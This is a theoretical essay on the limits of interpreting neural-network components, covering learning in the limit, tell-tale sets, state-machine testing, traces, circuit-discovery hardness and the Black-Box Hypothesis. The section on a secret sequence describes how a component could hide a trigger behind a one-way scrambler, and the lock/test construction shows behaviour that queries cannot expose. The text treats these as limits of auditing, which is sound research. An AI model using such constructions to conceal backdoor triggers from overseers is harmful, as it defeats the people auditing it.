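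The proof uses an adversary who chooses the order of the texts. Mehrotra, Yu and colleagues (2026) note in *Differentially Private Language Generation and Identification in the Limit* that the same classes are identifiable when the positive texts are instead drawn independently at random, so random drawing doesn't help.

### Tell-tale sets

In 1980, Dana Angluin found the exact condition for identifying a class from positive records. Describe each explanation by the set L of inputs on which it predicts "on". A *tell-tale set* for L is a finite set T of inputs such that

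T ⊆ L, and no L′ in the class satisfies T ⊆ L′ ⊊ L.

Once every input in T has appeared, no smaller set in the class fits the record. A class is identifiable from positive records exactly when each of its members has a tell-tale set. If the learner must be a program, there must also be a program that lists the members of each tell-tale set, though it need not signal when a list is complete.

The condition is sufficient because the learner can guess the first set on its list that contains every input seen so far and whose tell-tale set is among those inputs. If it settles on L, the correct set is a subset of L that contains L's tell-tale set, so it must equal L.

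The condition is necessary because if a learner succeeds on L, some finite record from L must fix its guess at L, so that no further inputs from L can change it. Otherwise an adversary could keep making the learner change its guess while still presenting all of L. The inputs in that finite record form a tell-tale set. If the class also included a proper subset L′ of L containing these inputs, a record of L′ could begin in the same way, and the learner would keep guessing L because every later input would also belong to L.

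The tell-tale condition treats added and missing inputs differently. Suppose a feature fires on every French text and possibly on one text in another language. The extra text, if it exists, is a tell-tale set by itself, so the learner can name "French" until a text in another language appears. Now suppose the feature fires on every French text with at most one exception. No finite set of French texts can be a tell-tale for "French", because the exception could be any French text outside the set. A positive record can therefore correct a description that is too narrow but not one that is too broad, because the broad description still fits however long the record grows.

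Lange and colleagues discuss the natural remedy of naming the smallest set that fits the data. A smallest set may not exist, though, and they report that a learner can identify some classes only if it sometimes guesses too broadly.

If the feature is known to be silent on exactly one French text, a learner can find that text from positive records alone. But Li and colleagues point out that no learner can succeed if one entry in the record may be wrong, because a list of all French texts is then an acceptable record for every possible exception.

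### Activation records

A list of top-activating texts resembles one of Gold's positive records, since the researcher keeps a text only if the component fires on it. The analogy is imperfect because such lists are finite and favour strong activations, while Gold's records eventually include every positive case. But it explains why activating texts alone can't expose an overly broad description.

The analogy fails because activation records usually include zeros. A component of a language model has a value at every token, and researchers normally store all of these values. If we treat the text up to each token as a separate input, a 32-token example in which the feature fires once provides one positive case and 31 negative ones.

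In principle, these zeros could even make the record complete. Suppose the component is silent on some text but fires later if the text continues in a certain way. A record of all firing texts, with every token's value, would then include the silent text as the beginning of a firing one. If every silent text has such a continuation, the record covers all texts.

Real records contain a few dozen short passages, and all their zeros come from near a firing token. They therefore provide little evidence about passages in which the component never fires, which is why most scoring methods add random texts. Because the records do include zeros, Gold's obstacle strictly applies only to someone who looks at firing tokens alone. Anyone else has some negative cases, but these may not be the ones needed to rule out wrong explanations.

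### A short list of guesses

A researcher limited to positive records could aim for a list of candidate explanations instead of a single answer. *A Characterization of List Language Identification in the Limit* (Charikar, Pabbaraju and Tewari, 2025) lets the learner name up to k explanations at each step and requires only that, from some point on, the list always contains a correct one.

For the feature that may be silent on one French text, two guesses are enough. The first is always "every French text". For the second, the learner lists all French texts in a fixed order and guesses that the exception is the first one that hasn't yet appeared. If there is an exception, every text before it eventually appears and the exception never does, so the second guess eventually becomes correct and stays correct.

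Charikar and colleagues prove that k guesses are enough exactly when the class is a union of k classes that are each identifiable with one guess. The table applies this to the French examples.

| The feature fires on | Guesses needed with positive records | Guesses needed with complete records |
|---|---|---|
| French texts, and possibly one other text | 1 | 1 |
| All French texts, or a finite collection of them | 2 | 1 |
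| French texts, with at most one exception | 2 | 1 |
| French texts, with at most two exceptions | 3 | 1 |
| French texts, with any finite number of exceptions | No fixed number is enough | 1 |

When k guesses are enough and the positive cases are random draws, the probability that the list omits the right explanation falls exponentially with the number of draws. The rate depends on the unknown distribution, so the researcher still can't tell when to stop. Even when a list of two guesses contains the right explanation, she can't tell which one it is from positive cases alone. For the French feature, she would need one query, on the proposed exception.

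### A hidden counter

Limiting the size of an explanation can make it identifiable with finitely many probes, rather than only in the limit. In Edward Moore's 1956 paper *Gedanken-experiments on Sequential Machines*, an experimenter feeds symbols to a sealed machine with finitely many states and sees only its outputs. Moore proved that for any finite experiment, some other machine would have given the same outputs but would behave differently in a further experiment. He also proved that a finite experiment can identify the machine if the experimenter knows how many states it has, no two states behave alike, and it can get from any state to any other. The last condition matters because she can't restart the machine, whereas a researcher can restart a language model by beginning a new text.

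The two-state quotation detector, which is on inside a quotation, shows why the limit is necessary. Suppose the real component also has a hidden counter and stays off permanently after the sixth quotation mark. It needs seven states, one for each count from 0 to 5 and one for six or more. It agrees with the two-state detector on every text with at most six quotation marks, and the shortest text that distinguishes them is seven quotation marks in a row.

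That test would miss a counter that stops the detector after 1,000 marks. For any finite set of texts the researcher tries, a counter with a high enough limit passes every test, provided the limit is even so that the detector is off when it stops. But if she knows that the component has at most seven states, she can rule out every counter whose limit would require more.

Engineers face a similar problem when they check whether a device matches its design, which Lee and Yannakakis, in *Conformance Testing*, treat for systems that finite-state machines can model. Vasilevskii in 1973 and Chow in 1978 described test suites for devices that may have more states than the design. If the component may have k extra states, the researcher proceeds as follows:

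1. For each state of the proposed machine, she picks a text that leads to it. For the quotation detector, these are the empty text and a single quotation mark.
2. She extends each of these texts with every sequence of up to k + 1 symbols.
3. She checks which state each extended text leads to, adding further symbols if necessary. Here the on/off value is enough, because the two states have different values.

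The two texts from the first step give different values, so they must lead to different states of the component. Until she has reached every state, each additional symbol reaches at least one new state, so k symbols are enough to reach them all. The last symbol then checks every move out of every state. If all the values match the proposal, the proposal is correct on texts of every length.

| States allowed | Extra states | Texts to test with 2 symbols | Texts to test with 50,000 symbols |
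|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 5 | 100,001 |
| 3 | 1 | 11 | About 5 billion |
| 7 | 5 | 191 | About 3 × 10^28 |
| 20 | 18 | 1,572,863 | About 4 × 10^89 |

The five texts in the first row are the membership queries that Angluin's algorithm made before its first proposal. They would have proved the proposal correct if the researcher had known that two states were enough.

Choosing the texts more cleverly cannot avoid the exponential growth. For any secret sequence of m symbols, a machine with at most m + 1 extra states can match the quotation detector on every text except that sequence. The machine follows the sequence one symbol at a time and returns to normal behaviour at the first mismatch or, if the whole sequence matches, after giving one wrong value at the end. With two symbols there are 2^m such machines, and ruling them all out takes 2^m texts, as in the single-exception class. A plain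 counter is much easier to detect, because one long run of quotation marks tests every limit below its length, but the researcher has to guess what the component counts.

Restarting can also hide a counter. *Using a Minimal Number of Resets when Testing from a Finite State Machine* warns that resets split a test into shorter sequences, which may make it less likely to find faults that involve extra states. By analogy, a thousand separate 32-token passages never take a component past its 32nd token, but a single 32,000-token passage could expose a counter with a much higher limit.

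A passed test suite supports the claim that either the proposal is right or the component has more states than the researcher allowed. To rule out the second possibility, she needs a reason for her limit on the number of states, and she can't get one from the answers to her queries. A maximum text length gives a limit, but usually an enormous one. The weights give another, since the network is itself a program of known length.

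## What observing intermediate steps adds

The quotation detector and its rival with a hidden counter give the same on/off values on every text with at most six quotation marks, but their internal states differ after two. The two-state detector is then back in its starting state, while the rival is in its third. A researcher who can watch the component's intermediate values, without changing them, could notice this difference on the text qq. How much she learns depends on what the record contains and whether she can interpret it.

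### Running times

The least informative record adds only a rough running time to each answer. Papazov and Flammarion, whose learner for polynomial-time functions discards programs that overrun, prove that with such times a learner can identify every function that a program computes, including functions whose programs run forever on some inputs. (The learner receives only the inputs on which the program halts.)

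The stated times need to be right only up to an unknown constant factor. A robot could time a terminal's answers with its own clock, for example, without knowing how many steps the terminal takes per second. If the unknown program is a Turing machine, the learner numbers all such machines and starts with C = 1:

1. It runs the first C machines on every input seen so far, and stops each run after C times the stated time.
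2. If any machine gives all the right answers within its time, the learner names the first one that does.
3. Otherwise it raises C by one and tries again.

Eventually C is large enough to allow for a correct machine and its constant, and each wrong machine before it has failed on some input. The search is too slow to be practical, because the number of machines grows faster than exponentially with their size. A clock adds nothing for components, because the length of the text already determines the running time.

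### Visible actions

A Turing machine reads and writes symbols on a tape, one cell at a time, following a finite table of rules. In Papazov and Flammarion's second model, the learner sees every symbol the machine reads or writes and every move it makes, but not its internal state.

Papazov and Flammarion use *characteristic sets* to study whether action records reduce the amount of data a learner needs. A characteristic set for a particular learner is a set of inputs that is enough for it to name a correct explanation, whatever other inputs it also sees. They prove that no learner has characteristic sets whose total length, counting inputs, outputs and action records, is polynomial in the size of the machine, even if all the machines run in linear time.

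The proof takes any program P and builds two machines, Y and N, that each run P for n steps when given a text of n symbols. If P has stopped by then, Y outputs 1 and N outputs 0. If P is still running, both machines halt in the same way. So if P stops after a million steps, Y and N behave identically on every text shorter than a million symbols, and if P never stops, they behave identically on all texts. A researcher could use any computable limit on the length of characteristic sets to work out how long to run P before concluding that it never stops. That would solve the halting problem, which no program can do.

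A single text of a million symbols still separates Y from N, so the proof is about the length of the inputs, not their number. It is an open question whether an efficient learner could succeed with polynomially many inputs of any length. Observing the machines' internal states on shorter texts wouldn't help either, because Y and N differ only in a step that neither machine takes on those texts.

### Sequences of states

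In *Language Identification in the Limit with Computational Trace*, Peng, Saberi and Velegkas (2026) return to positive records, but pair each input with a *trace*, the full sequence of states the machine passes through. They prove that with perfect traces a learner can identify every language that a Turing machine recognises. Without traces, by Gold's theorem, it cannot even identify all the languages that finite automata recognise.

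The method is simple for finite automata. Papernotes' summary of *Language Identification in the Limit with Computational Trace* describes a learner that records each state and transition as it appears, and assumes that every transition it hasn't seen leads to a rejecting state that the automaton never leaves. The automaton has finitely many transitions, so all those needed to identify the language eventually appear.

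One text can be enough to identify the quotation detector if the researcher can see its states. On wqwqq, they are outside, outside, inside, inside, outside, inside. This trace shows where each symbol leads from each of the two states. Neither symbol ever leads to a third state, so no others are reachable. If the researcher also reads the on/off value at each step, she can be certain that she has the whole automaton. Without the trace, she had to assume a limit on the number of states, and a limit of 20 meant testing over a million texts.

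The names of the states don't need to mean anything. "17" and "42" would work as well as "outside" and "inside", as long as each state always has the same name and no two states share one.

### A few colours per step

Charikar, Kleinberg and Pabbaraju (2026), in *Language Identification with Succinct Machine-Independent Traces*, ask how much of this information the learner needs. They replace the states with a few *colours*. Each candidate set L of "on" texts has its own rule for colouring texts. The trace of a text under L lists the colours of its prefixes, from the empty text to the whole text.

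They then modify Angluin's tell-tale condition. A countable class is identifiable from positive records with these traces exactly when each L in the class has a finite subset T such that, for every L′ in the class with L′ ⊊ L,

T ⊄ L′, or some x in L′ has different traces under L′ and L.

The first alternative is the original condition. The second allows a trace to expose an explanation that is too broad.

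With an alphabet of k symbols, k + 1 colours are enough to satisfy the second alternative for every nested pair, so every countable class becomes identifiable. To colour a text, count the symbols that could come next and still leave some way to reach an "on" text, and add 1 if the component is on already. (A text from which no "on" text is reachable gets colour 1.)

Suppose a component is either always on, or on unless the text begins with two quotation marks, in which case it stays off. Under both explanations, every beginning of an "on" text is also on, so a positive record contains no zeros that could separate them. The colours for the text qw do separate them:

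| Text so far | Always on | On unless the text begins with qq |
|---|---|---|
| (empty) | 2 + 1 = 3 | 2 + 1 = 3 |
| q | 2 + 1 = 3 | 1 + 1 = 2 |
| qw | 2 + 1 = 3 | 2 + 1 = 3 |

The second explanation allows only w after q, and the colour drops to 2. The learner can therefore reject "always on" without seeing a text that begins with qq. A positive record of the smaller set would never contain such a text.

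A learner could handle these two candidates without traces, because qq is a tell-tale for "always on". It needs traces if the class includes "on unless the text begins with i quotation marks" for every i, because "always on" then has no tell-tale set. The colours distinguish each rival from "always on", but only on a text that begins with i − 1 quotation marks. If the component is always on, the learner settles on the right explanation but never gets a signal to stop.

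### Corrupted traces

In the example, the two traces differ at a single step, so one wrong colour there would hide the difference. Charikar and colleagues let an adversary change up to ℓ colours in each trace, where the learner knows ℓ. To be distinguishable, two candidates then need traces that differ in more than 2ℓ places on some text, because otherwise ℓ changes to each could make them identical. Charikar and colleagues spread each difference over enough steps by counting continuations of up to 2ℓ + 1 symbols instead of one. This takes many more colours, for example 64 instead of 3 with two symbols and one change per trace.

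Peng and colleagues found that how much corruption is tolerable depends on the kind of machine. According to Papernotes, finite automata remain identifiable when an adversary corrupts any fixed fraction below 1 of each trace, even 99.9 percent. For deterministic pushdown automata, which add a stack to a finite automaton, the corrupted fraction has to shrink towards zero as traces get longer. For Turing machines, only a bounded number of errors per trace is tolerable.

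The surprising figure for finite automata arises because the learner uses the states that still appear in the trace to limit the automaton's size, instead of trying to copy its moves. This limit leaves finitely many candidates, and any finite class is identifiable from positive records without traces.

### Activations come without a code

Charikar and colleagues' learner must be able to compute the colours that each candidate predicts. Papazov and Flammarion's learner is also given the type of machine it observes. Explanations of network components seldom include predictions about intermediate steps. A researcher may propose that a component computes a French signal without specifying which of several thousand activations carry the signal or what values they take. She then has to supply a *decoder*, a rule that turns activations into the explanation's intermediate values, and she usually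 chooses it after seeing the activations. In the XOR networks described earlier, one circuit had hundreds of consistent mappings of this kind.

Some conclusions hold under every decoder. The two ReLU functions that gave XOR on the corner inputs have these hidden values:

| Input | max(0, a + b), max(0, a + b − 1) | max(0, a − b), max(0, b − a) |
|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| 01 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
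| 10 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| 11 | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

The first network has the same hidden values on 01 and 10. Design 2 requires different intermediate values on those inputs, and no decoder can produce two different values from the same hidden values, so Design 2 is wrong for this network. The second network has the same hidden values on 00 and 11, which rules out Design 1.

But the argument works only when different inputs produce the same activations. Suppose each network has two more hidden neurons that copy a and b, and the output ignores them. All four inputs now produce different activations, and a decoder can compute the intermediate values of either design from the copies. Restricting the researcher to simple decoders doesn't help, because each of the four gates involved needs only a weighted sum and a threshold. Testing the decoders on fresh inputs doesn't help either, because the decoders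 for both designs will pass. Observation alone can show that the information is present, but not whether the output depends on it.

Real activations rarely match exactly, so the researcher also has to decide how large a difference to tolerate. A small difference might be irrelevant, or it might be the signal she is looking for.

This objection applies less to Peng and colleagues' result, because the learner for finite automata only needs to recognise when a state recurs. A recurrent network could in principle meet that requirement, but a transformer keeps values for every earlier token, so its full state grows with the text and never recurs. To treat two moments as the same state, the researcher must again supply a decoder by choosing which values to ignore.

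### Traces designed to help

The coloured traces also differ from activations in their purpose, because the colours are chosen to tell the candidates apart and need not correspond to anything the automaton computes. For infinite regular languages, Charikar and colleagues need only two colours, whatever the size of the alphabet. They go through the candidates in order, add redundant states to each automaton where necessary, and colour its states so that its traces conflict with those of every larger set earlier in the list.

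*Globally Consistent Coloring Schemes for Language Identification* (Charikar, Kleinberg and Pabbaraju, 2026) reduces the trace to one mark, red or blue, at the end of each text. This is enough to identify the language in every countable collection of infinite languages. For example, a feature might fire on all French texts with at most one exception. For each possible exception, the designer picks a different French text and marks it red if the feature has that exception, and blue if it has none. A red mark on a certain recipe might then mean that the feature does not fire on a certain poem. This resembles the private codes that Goldman and Kearns excluded from teaching.

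The designer needs to know the whole collection to choose these marks. Charikar and colleagues prove that a single assignment of marks can work for all such collections at once, but also that no explicit rule with finitely many colours can define one. (Their notion of explicit covers essentially every natural construction.)

The scheme with k + 1 colours is less arbitrary because its colours describe which continuations can still turn the component on. But the colours depend only on the set of "on" texts, so two designs that agree on every input have identical colours. The researcher therefore could not learn how the component works from even a perfect trace of them. Ordinary training adjusts activations to improve the network's output, not to make them informative to an observer.

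### Following a secret sequence

Most of these theorems also overcome a difficulty that a researcher who can make queries doesn't have. She can see when a component is off, and complete records already make every class with computable predictions identifiable in the limit. For her, the benefit of observing intermediate steps would be needing fewer queries, and in favourable cases the reduction is very large.

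The earlier example was a machine that matches the quotation detector except on one secret sequence. If that sequence has 20 symbols, finding it from on/off values alone can take about a million texts. But the machine follows the sequence one symbol at a time, and the first wrong symbol sends it into the two ordinary states, which then keep recurring. A researcher who can recognise states can therefore run a long text, find the symbol that led into the recurring states, and replace it with the other symbol. Each run corrects at least one symbol, so she reaches the exception in at most 21 runs, without a code for the states or help from a designer.

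The saving depends on the machine revealing partial progress. The machine could instead wait for all 20 symbols, scramble them with a one-way function, and compare the result with a stored value. A sequence with 19 correct symbols would then look no closer to the secret than one with none, and she would again have to try about a million texts. Ordinary training seems unlikely to produce such a scrambler, but someone who wanted to hide a trigger could build one.

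## What reading the weights adds

A component that scrambles its input and compares the result with a stored value shows no partial progress while it runs, but its weights still determine its output on every input. Someone with the weights and unlimited computing power therefore needs no queries. Working out all sixteen outputs on paper for the detector with four yes/no inputs saves no work, though, because it amounts to running the sixteen queries by hand. The weights help only if someone can use them to learn about the function with less work than evaluating it on every input.

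How much reading the weights helps a researcher depends on how the component computes its function. If a component is on for exactly one of 2^20 inputs, finding that input can take 1,048,575 queries. But if the component is a single neuron, the signs of its weights show which input it is. With four inputs, for example, max(0, −x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − x₄ − 1) is positive only on 0110. The narrow bump of width δ, which takes on the order of 1/δ queries to find, is just as easy to read from the weights. It consists of three neurons, and the weights and bias of each one show where it bends. If the component is a scrambler, however, the researcher can read the stored value but must still invert a one-way function to find the input that produces it. That may take a million trials, even if the scrambler is on for exactly the same input as the single neuron and no query could tell them apart.

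### Searching for a distinguishing input

Suppose the component is a Boolean circuit C, a network of logic gates, and the proposed explanation e is also a circuit. Feed both the same input and connect their outputs to an XOR gate:

M(x) = C(x) XOR e(x)

M is on exactly when C and the explanation disagree, so a distinguishing input is any input that turns M on. Deciding whether some input turns a given circuit on is called *Circuit-SAT*. It is NP-complete, so an efficient method that always works exists only if P equals NP. Checking an explanation can't be easier in general, because checking the explanation "never on" means deciding whether C is ever on. A researcher who wants to answer her own equivalence queries from the weights therefore has to solve Circuit-SAT.

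The same holds for ReLU networks. When a and b are 0 or 1, max(0, a + b − 1) computes AND and max(0, 1 − a) computes NOT, so a ReLU network of similar size can imitate any circuit on yes/no inputs. Allowing every value between 0 and 1 doesn't make the problem easier. Let F be the imitating network and define

G(x) = max(0, F(x) − K × Σ min(xᵢ, 1 − xᵢ))

The sum is 0 when every input is 0 or 1 and positive otherwise. If K is large enough, G is 0 everywhere exactly when the original circuit is never on. (Each minimum equals xᵢ − max(0, 2xᵢ − 1), so G is itself a ReLU network.)

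When inputs are real-valued, any finite set of queries can miss a small enough region where the component and the explanation differ. If both are ReLU networks, a researcher with the weights can check for such regions by going through the combinations of active and inactive neurons across the two. Both networks are affine within each combination, so linear programming can quickly find an input where they differ or show that there is none. The search is finite but may be very long, since fifty neurons have about 10^15 combinations.

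NP-hardness concerns the worst case, and engineers routinely check whether two hardware designs agree on every input. *A Version Space Approach for Digital Circuit Analysis* (Thornton, 2026) reports that satisfiability solvers and computer algebra have solved that problem in practice. These methods work well when the two designs share many internal signals, but a network and a person's explanation of it probably don't. The explanation also has to be written as a program. To check "French and contains a number", somebody must first write a French detector, and the network and the program may then disagree on an input only because the detector is wrong.

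### The complexity of circuit discovery

Finding an explanation is a different problem from checking one. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2024) analyses the search for circuits in multilayer perceptrons when the researcher has all the weights. A circuit here is a set of neurons, and it is *sufficient* if it gives the same output as the full network when every other neuron is removed. A *local* circuit has to do this on one given input, and a *global* circuit on every input.

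Testing a local candidate takes a single run, but fifty neurons again give about 10^15 candidates. Testing a global circuit requires an equivalence check, since the circuit must agree with the network on every input. Deciding whether a small circuit of this kind exists is a problem in the class Σ₂ᵖ, where even a correct answer may be hard to verify. Adolfi and colleagues prove that many circuit-finding problems are NP-hard and that some are Σ₂ᵖ-hard. Besides sufficient circuits, they study neurons that every sufficient circuit contains, neurons whose removal changes what the network does, and neurons that respond mainly to one concept.

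Many of these problems remain hard even for shallow networks or circuits with few layers. They also remain hard if we accept an approximate answer, such as a circuit whose size is within a fixed number of neurons, or a fixed factor, of the smallest. Randomised methods that are right with high probability don't help either.

Circuits are easier to find under a weaker requirement. A *quasi-minimal* circuit is sufficient and contains at least one identified neuron whose removal breaks it. For a single input, a researcher can find one by listing the neurons and removing them in order. The network works with none removed and, we can assume, fails with all removed, so at some point removing one more neuron makes it fail. Binary search finds such a point in about 20 runs for a million neurons. The resulting circuit may still include thousands of neurons that contribute nothing, and the identified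 neuron may matter only in this circuit, because the full network may have a backup for it, as GPT-2 did for each of the three connections in its smallest indirect-object circuit.

These theorems allow arbitrary weights, and trained networks may be easier cases. Still, the theorems explain why researchers rely on search heuristics, which seldom guarantee that a small circuit they find is the smallest.

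### What a program adds in principle

Hardness results don't settle whether a program contains information about the function it computes that queries could not provide even with unlimited time. When the set of inputs is finite, the program contains no such information, because querying every input produces the whole table of values. The answer is less obvious when the inputs are texts of any length.

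A method *decides* a property of functions if it always stops with the right answer, yes or no. In 1957, Kreisel, Lacombe and Shoenfield proved a theorem about functions whose programs always halt. If some method can decide a property from the program, another can decide it from queries alone. The property "never on" illustrates why reading the program doesn't help. Suppose a method D could decide it from the text of any program that always halts. Then somebody could write the following program Q:

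1. On the nth input, run D on the text of Q for n steps. (A standard result allows a program to use its own text.)
2. If D has answered "never on" by then, output on. Otherwise output off.

Q always halts. If D outputs "never on", Q comes on for every later input, and if D outputs "sometimes on", Q never comes on. D is wrong in both cases, so no such method exists.

A method *semi-decides* a property if it stops when the property holds and runs forever otherwise. Reading the program can help with semi-deciding, as Friedberg showed in 1958. For example, suppose a component reads a row of quotation marks and either never comes on or first comes on after n of them. The component is *regular* if it never comes on, or if some program with fewer than half as many binary digits as n prints n. Such a program exists for 2^1,000,000 but not for most numbers.

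No method that only queries a component can semi-decide whether it is regular. A component that never comes on is regular, so the method must accept it after finitely many "off" answers. The method would then also accept an irregular component that first comes on beyond the queried numbers, at a number with no short program, because both components give the same answers to those queries.

Suppose a researcher has a program of length k for the component. Let c be the length of a short loop that runs this program on longer and longer rows until the component comes on, then prints the length of that row.

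1. She queries every n with at most 2(k + c) binary digits.
2. If the component is off each time, she accepts. Should it come on later, its program and the loop together print n and are less than half as long as n, so the component is regular anyway.
3. If it first comes on at some n within that range, she runs every program less than half as long as n, all in parallel, and accepts if one of them prints n.

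She uses only the program's length, not its contents. Hoyrup and Rojas (2014), in *On the information carried by programs about the objects they compute*, prove that this is true in general for deciding or semi-deciding a property. A program is exactly as useful for these tasks as access to the function's values together with an upper bound on its *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of its shortest program. The bound is similar to the limit on the number of states in machine testing. But in general no algorithm can compute a program from the values and the bound, and Hoyrup and Rojas describe more elaborate tasks, for functions that may be undefined on some inputs, in which a program is strictly more useful.

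A neural network's architecture already bounds the length of its description. A network with a million 16-bit weights can be described in about 16 million bits plus some fixed code, whatever the weights are. A researcher who knows the architecture and can make queries therefore gains nothing, in this sense, from reading the weights. But the theorem doesn't account for time. In the example above, a bound of 16 million bits would require querying rows of up to about 2^32,000,000 quotation marks.

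### Running a program on its own text

When time is limited, a program can be worth far more than queries. In 2001, Boaz Barak and six colleagues constructed functions for which this is true however a programmer writes them. In the simplest version, the component contains two secret strings, α and β, each of 100 random binary digits, and has two modes:

- In *lock* mode it receives a string x. It returns β if x = α, and 100 zeros otherwise.
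- In *test* mode it receives the text of a program P. It runs P in lock mode on α for a limited time, and returns 1 if the result is β and 0 otherwise.

The rival component has the same test mode, but its lock mode always returns zeros. The two components differ on a single input.

A researcher with the program can distinguish the real component from the rival in one run, by giving the component its own program text in test mode. The real component runs its own lock mode on α, gets β and returns 1, while the rival gets zeros and returns 0. Obfuscating the program can't prevent this, because the test only runs it.

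A researcher limited to queries has to guess. In lock mode, each query has a 1 in 2^100 chance of being α. In test mode, she needs a program that returns β on α, and any program she submits without knowing the secrets has the same chance of doing so. After a billion billion queries, the chance that she has seen any difference is less than one in a trillion.

This version doesn't work for Boolean circuits, because a circuit accepts inputs of a fixed length and its own description is longer than that. Barak and his colleagues solved the problem with encryption. The component supplies the digits of α in encrypted form. Given two encrypted digits and the name of a gate, it returns the encrypted output of that gate. Someone who has the circuit can evaluate its lock mode gate by gate on the encrypted digits and obtain an encryption of β, which the component detects. They couldn't do this without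 the circuit, because they wouldn't know which gates to ask for. The encryption is secure as long as one-way functions exist.

In both cases, the researcher uses the program to compose queries she couldn't otherwise compose, without needing to understand it. Ordinary training is unlikely to produce such a component, or the scrambler, so the construction matters mainly because it proves that black-box access can be much weaker than white-box access, even when the function has a short program.

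### The Black-Box Hypothesis

The test works only if the researcher already knows that she has either the component or its rival. On other circuits it might give different verdicts for two circuits that compute the same function, so it doesn't define a property of all functions. Barak and his colleagues conjectured that without such advance knowledge the advantage disappears. Impagliazzo, Kabanets and colleagues (2017), in *Does Looking Inside a Circuit Help?*, call this the *Black-Box Hypothesis*:

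*If an efficient algorithm can decide a property of Boolean functions from any circuit for the function, then an efficient algorithm can decide it from queries and an upper bound on the circuit's size.*

"Efficient" means randomised and running in polynomial time. The size bound corresponds to the description-length bound in Hoyrup and Rojas's theorem. Williams and co-authors study variants with other kinds of program and other limits on the algorithm that analyses the program.

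Nobody has proved or refuted the hypothesis. Deciding from queries whether a function of n yes/no inputs ever outputs yes takes on the order of 2^n queries, or 2^(n/2) on a quantum computer. If the hypothesis is true, no efficient algorithm can decide this from the function's circuit either, a problem called Circuit-SAT, so P does not equal NP. An efficient algorithm for Circuit-SAT would therefore refute the hypothesis. Impagliazzo and colleagues conjecture that the hypothesis is false exactly when Circuit-SAT is fairly easy.

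They prove part of this. The *sensitivity* of a property at a function f is the number of inputs at which changing f's value would change whether f has the property. "Never on" has the greatest possible sensitivity at the function that is always off, because an exception at any of the 2^n inputs matters. Now suppose that a fast algorithm A decides some property from circuits, and that the property has high sensitivity at a function f with a small circuit. A researcher can use A to find out whether another circuit C is ever on:

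1. She adds random conditions to C to get a short list of circuits. If C is never on, neither are they. If C is on somewhere, then with probability at least 1/2 one of them is on for exactly one input.
2. She shifts the inputs of each circuit by a random amount, so that a single "on" input lands at a random place.
3. She combines each circuit with the circuit for f through an XOR gate. The result computes f if C is never on, and in the favourable case it computes f with one exception.
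4. She runs A on f and on each combination. If the verdicts differ, C is on somewhere.

One attempt detects an "on" input with probability at least s/2^(n+1), where s is the sensitivity, and further techniques raise this probability. The theorem covers properties whose sensitivity is exponentially high at some function that has a subexponential-size circuit. If an efficient algorithm can decide such a property given a function's circuit, then subexponential-size circuits can solve Circuit-SAT. For properties that depend only on how many inputs turn the component on, polynomial-size circuits are enough.

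This limits what anyone can expect from the weights. A fast, always correct way to tell whether a component is on for an odd number of inputs would also find hidden exceptions, and so would a fast test for simplicity. Impagliazzo and colleagues consider the problem of deciding whether a given circuit has an equivalent below a certain size. Solving this problem would show whether a component C is ever on, if C is first combined through an AND gate with a random function of a few extra inputs. If C is never on, the combination is always off and has a tiny equivalent circuit. Otherwise, every circuit for the combination must also compute the random function, which takes many gates. An efficient, reliable test for whether a component has a simpler equivalent would therefore solve Circuit-SAT.

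For some restricted kinds of program, we know whether reading the program helps. It clearly helps with a *read-once branching program*, a flow chart that checks yes/no properties and never checks the same one twice on any route. A researcher who can read the program can easily check whether it is ever on by looking for a route from the start to "on", while finding an input that turns it on can take exponentially many queries. Reading the program doesn't help much with formulas built from AND and OR gates in which each property occurs once, because a researcher can recover the whole formula with on the order of n² queries, where n is the number of properties.

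Thornton shows how large the advantage can be for decision diagrams, which are a similar kind of flow chart. One pass through a diagram gives the share of inputs for which its output is "on". If two functions of ten properties differ on a single input, their shares differ, so comparing the shares reveals the difference. Finding that input by random testing takes about 512 tries on average, or about 8,192 with fourteen properties. Equal shares don't show that two functions are the same, because one extra "on" input and one missing one cancel out. The main obstacle is getting a diagram small enough to use. No small diagram exists for a circuit that multiplies two numbers, and nobody has a general way to turn a trained network into a diagram of manageable size.

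### After the Exponential Time Hypothesis

In 2017, Impagliazzo and colleagues could support their conjecture by noting that the fast circuits in their theorem would disprove a version of the *Exponential Time Hypothesis*. The hypothesis stated that for some constant c > 0, every algorithm for 3-SAT, the problem of satisfying a list of conditions that each involve three variables, needs at least 2^(cn) steps on n variables. AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted it in October 2026. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives a method whose exponent grows more slowly than any fixed fraction of n. OpenAI's algorithm has an exponent on the order of n log log n / √(log n).

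The 2017 theorems are unaffected, because they state only what would follow from a counterexample to the Black-Box Hypothesis. But the argument supporting the Black-Box Hypothesis is now weaker. Because the Exponential Time Hypothesis is false, the fact that a counterexample would contradict it is no longer a reason to doubt that one exists. The remaining reason is that a counterexample would give a fast algorithm for Circuit-SAT, which the new results don't provide.

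The reason is that the size of a Circuit-SAT problem is measured by its number of inputs, while the standard conversion to 3-SAT adds a variable for every gate. A circuit with 100 inputs and 1,000 gates becomes a problem with about 1,100 variables. Even an algorithm that took 2^(n/10) steps on n variables would need 2^110 steps, whereas trying every input takes 2^100. The new algorithms eventually beat exhaustive search when the number of gates stays within a fixed multiple of the number of inputs, but general circuits can have far more gates. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) makes the same point about other problems, such as the travelling salesman problem, for which the conversion to 3-SAT adds too many variables. A running time of 2^o(n) is also far from polynomial, so the refutation doesn't settle the Black-Box Hypothesis.

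OpenAI's algorithm also doesn't help anyone search for distinguishing inputs in practice. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the algorithm is an exhaustive search on every problem with fewer than 2^131,071 variables and clauses, which includes every problem that fits in any computer's memory. Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) predicts that no version of the algorithm will ever beat the method that practical solvers already use.

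### Letting a solver choose the queries

Those practical solvers often succeed on problems that are hard in the worst case, and they can also make queries more informative. Thornton measured this gain in hardware circuits with secret keys. To stop unauthorised copying, a chip designer adds extra inputs to a circuit so that it works correctly only with the right key. An attacker has the full design except for the key, and a working chip that answers queries. The version space consists of keys, and the base-2 logarithm of its size is the number of bits still unknown.

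To choose a query, the attacker gives a solver two copies of the design that share their inputs but may have different keys. The solver looks for two keys that fit all earlier answers and an input on which the copies disagree. That input is the next query. If the solver proves that no such input exists, the remaining keys all produce the same output for every input, and the search is over.

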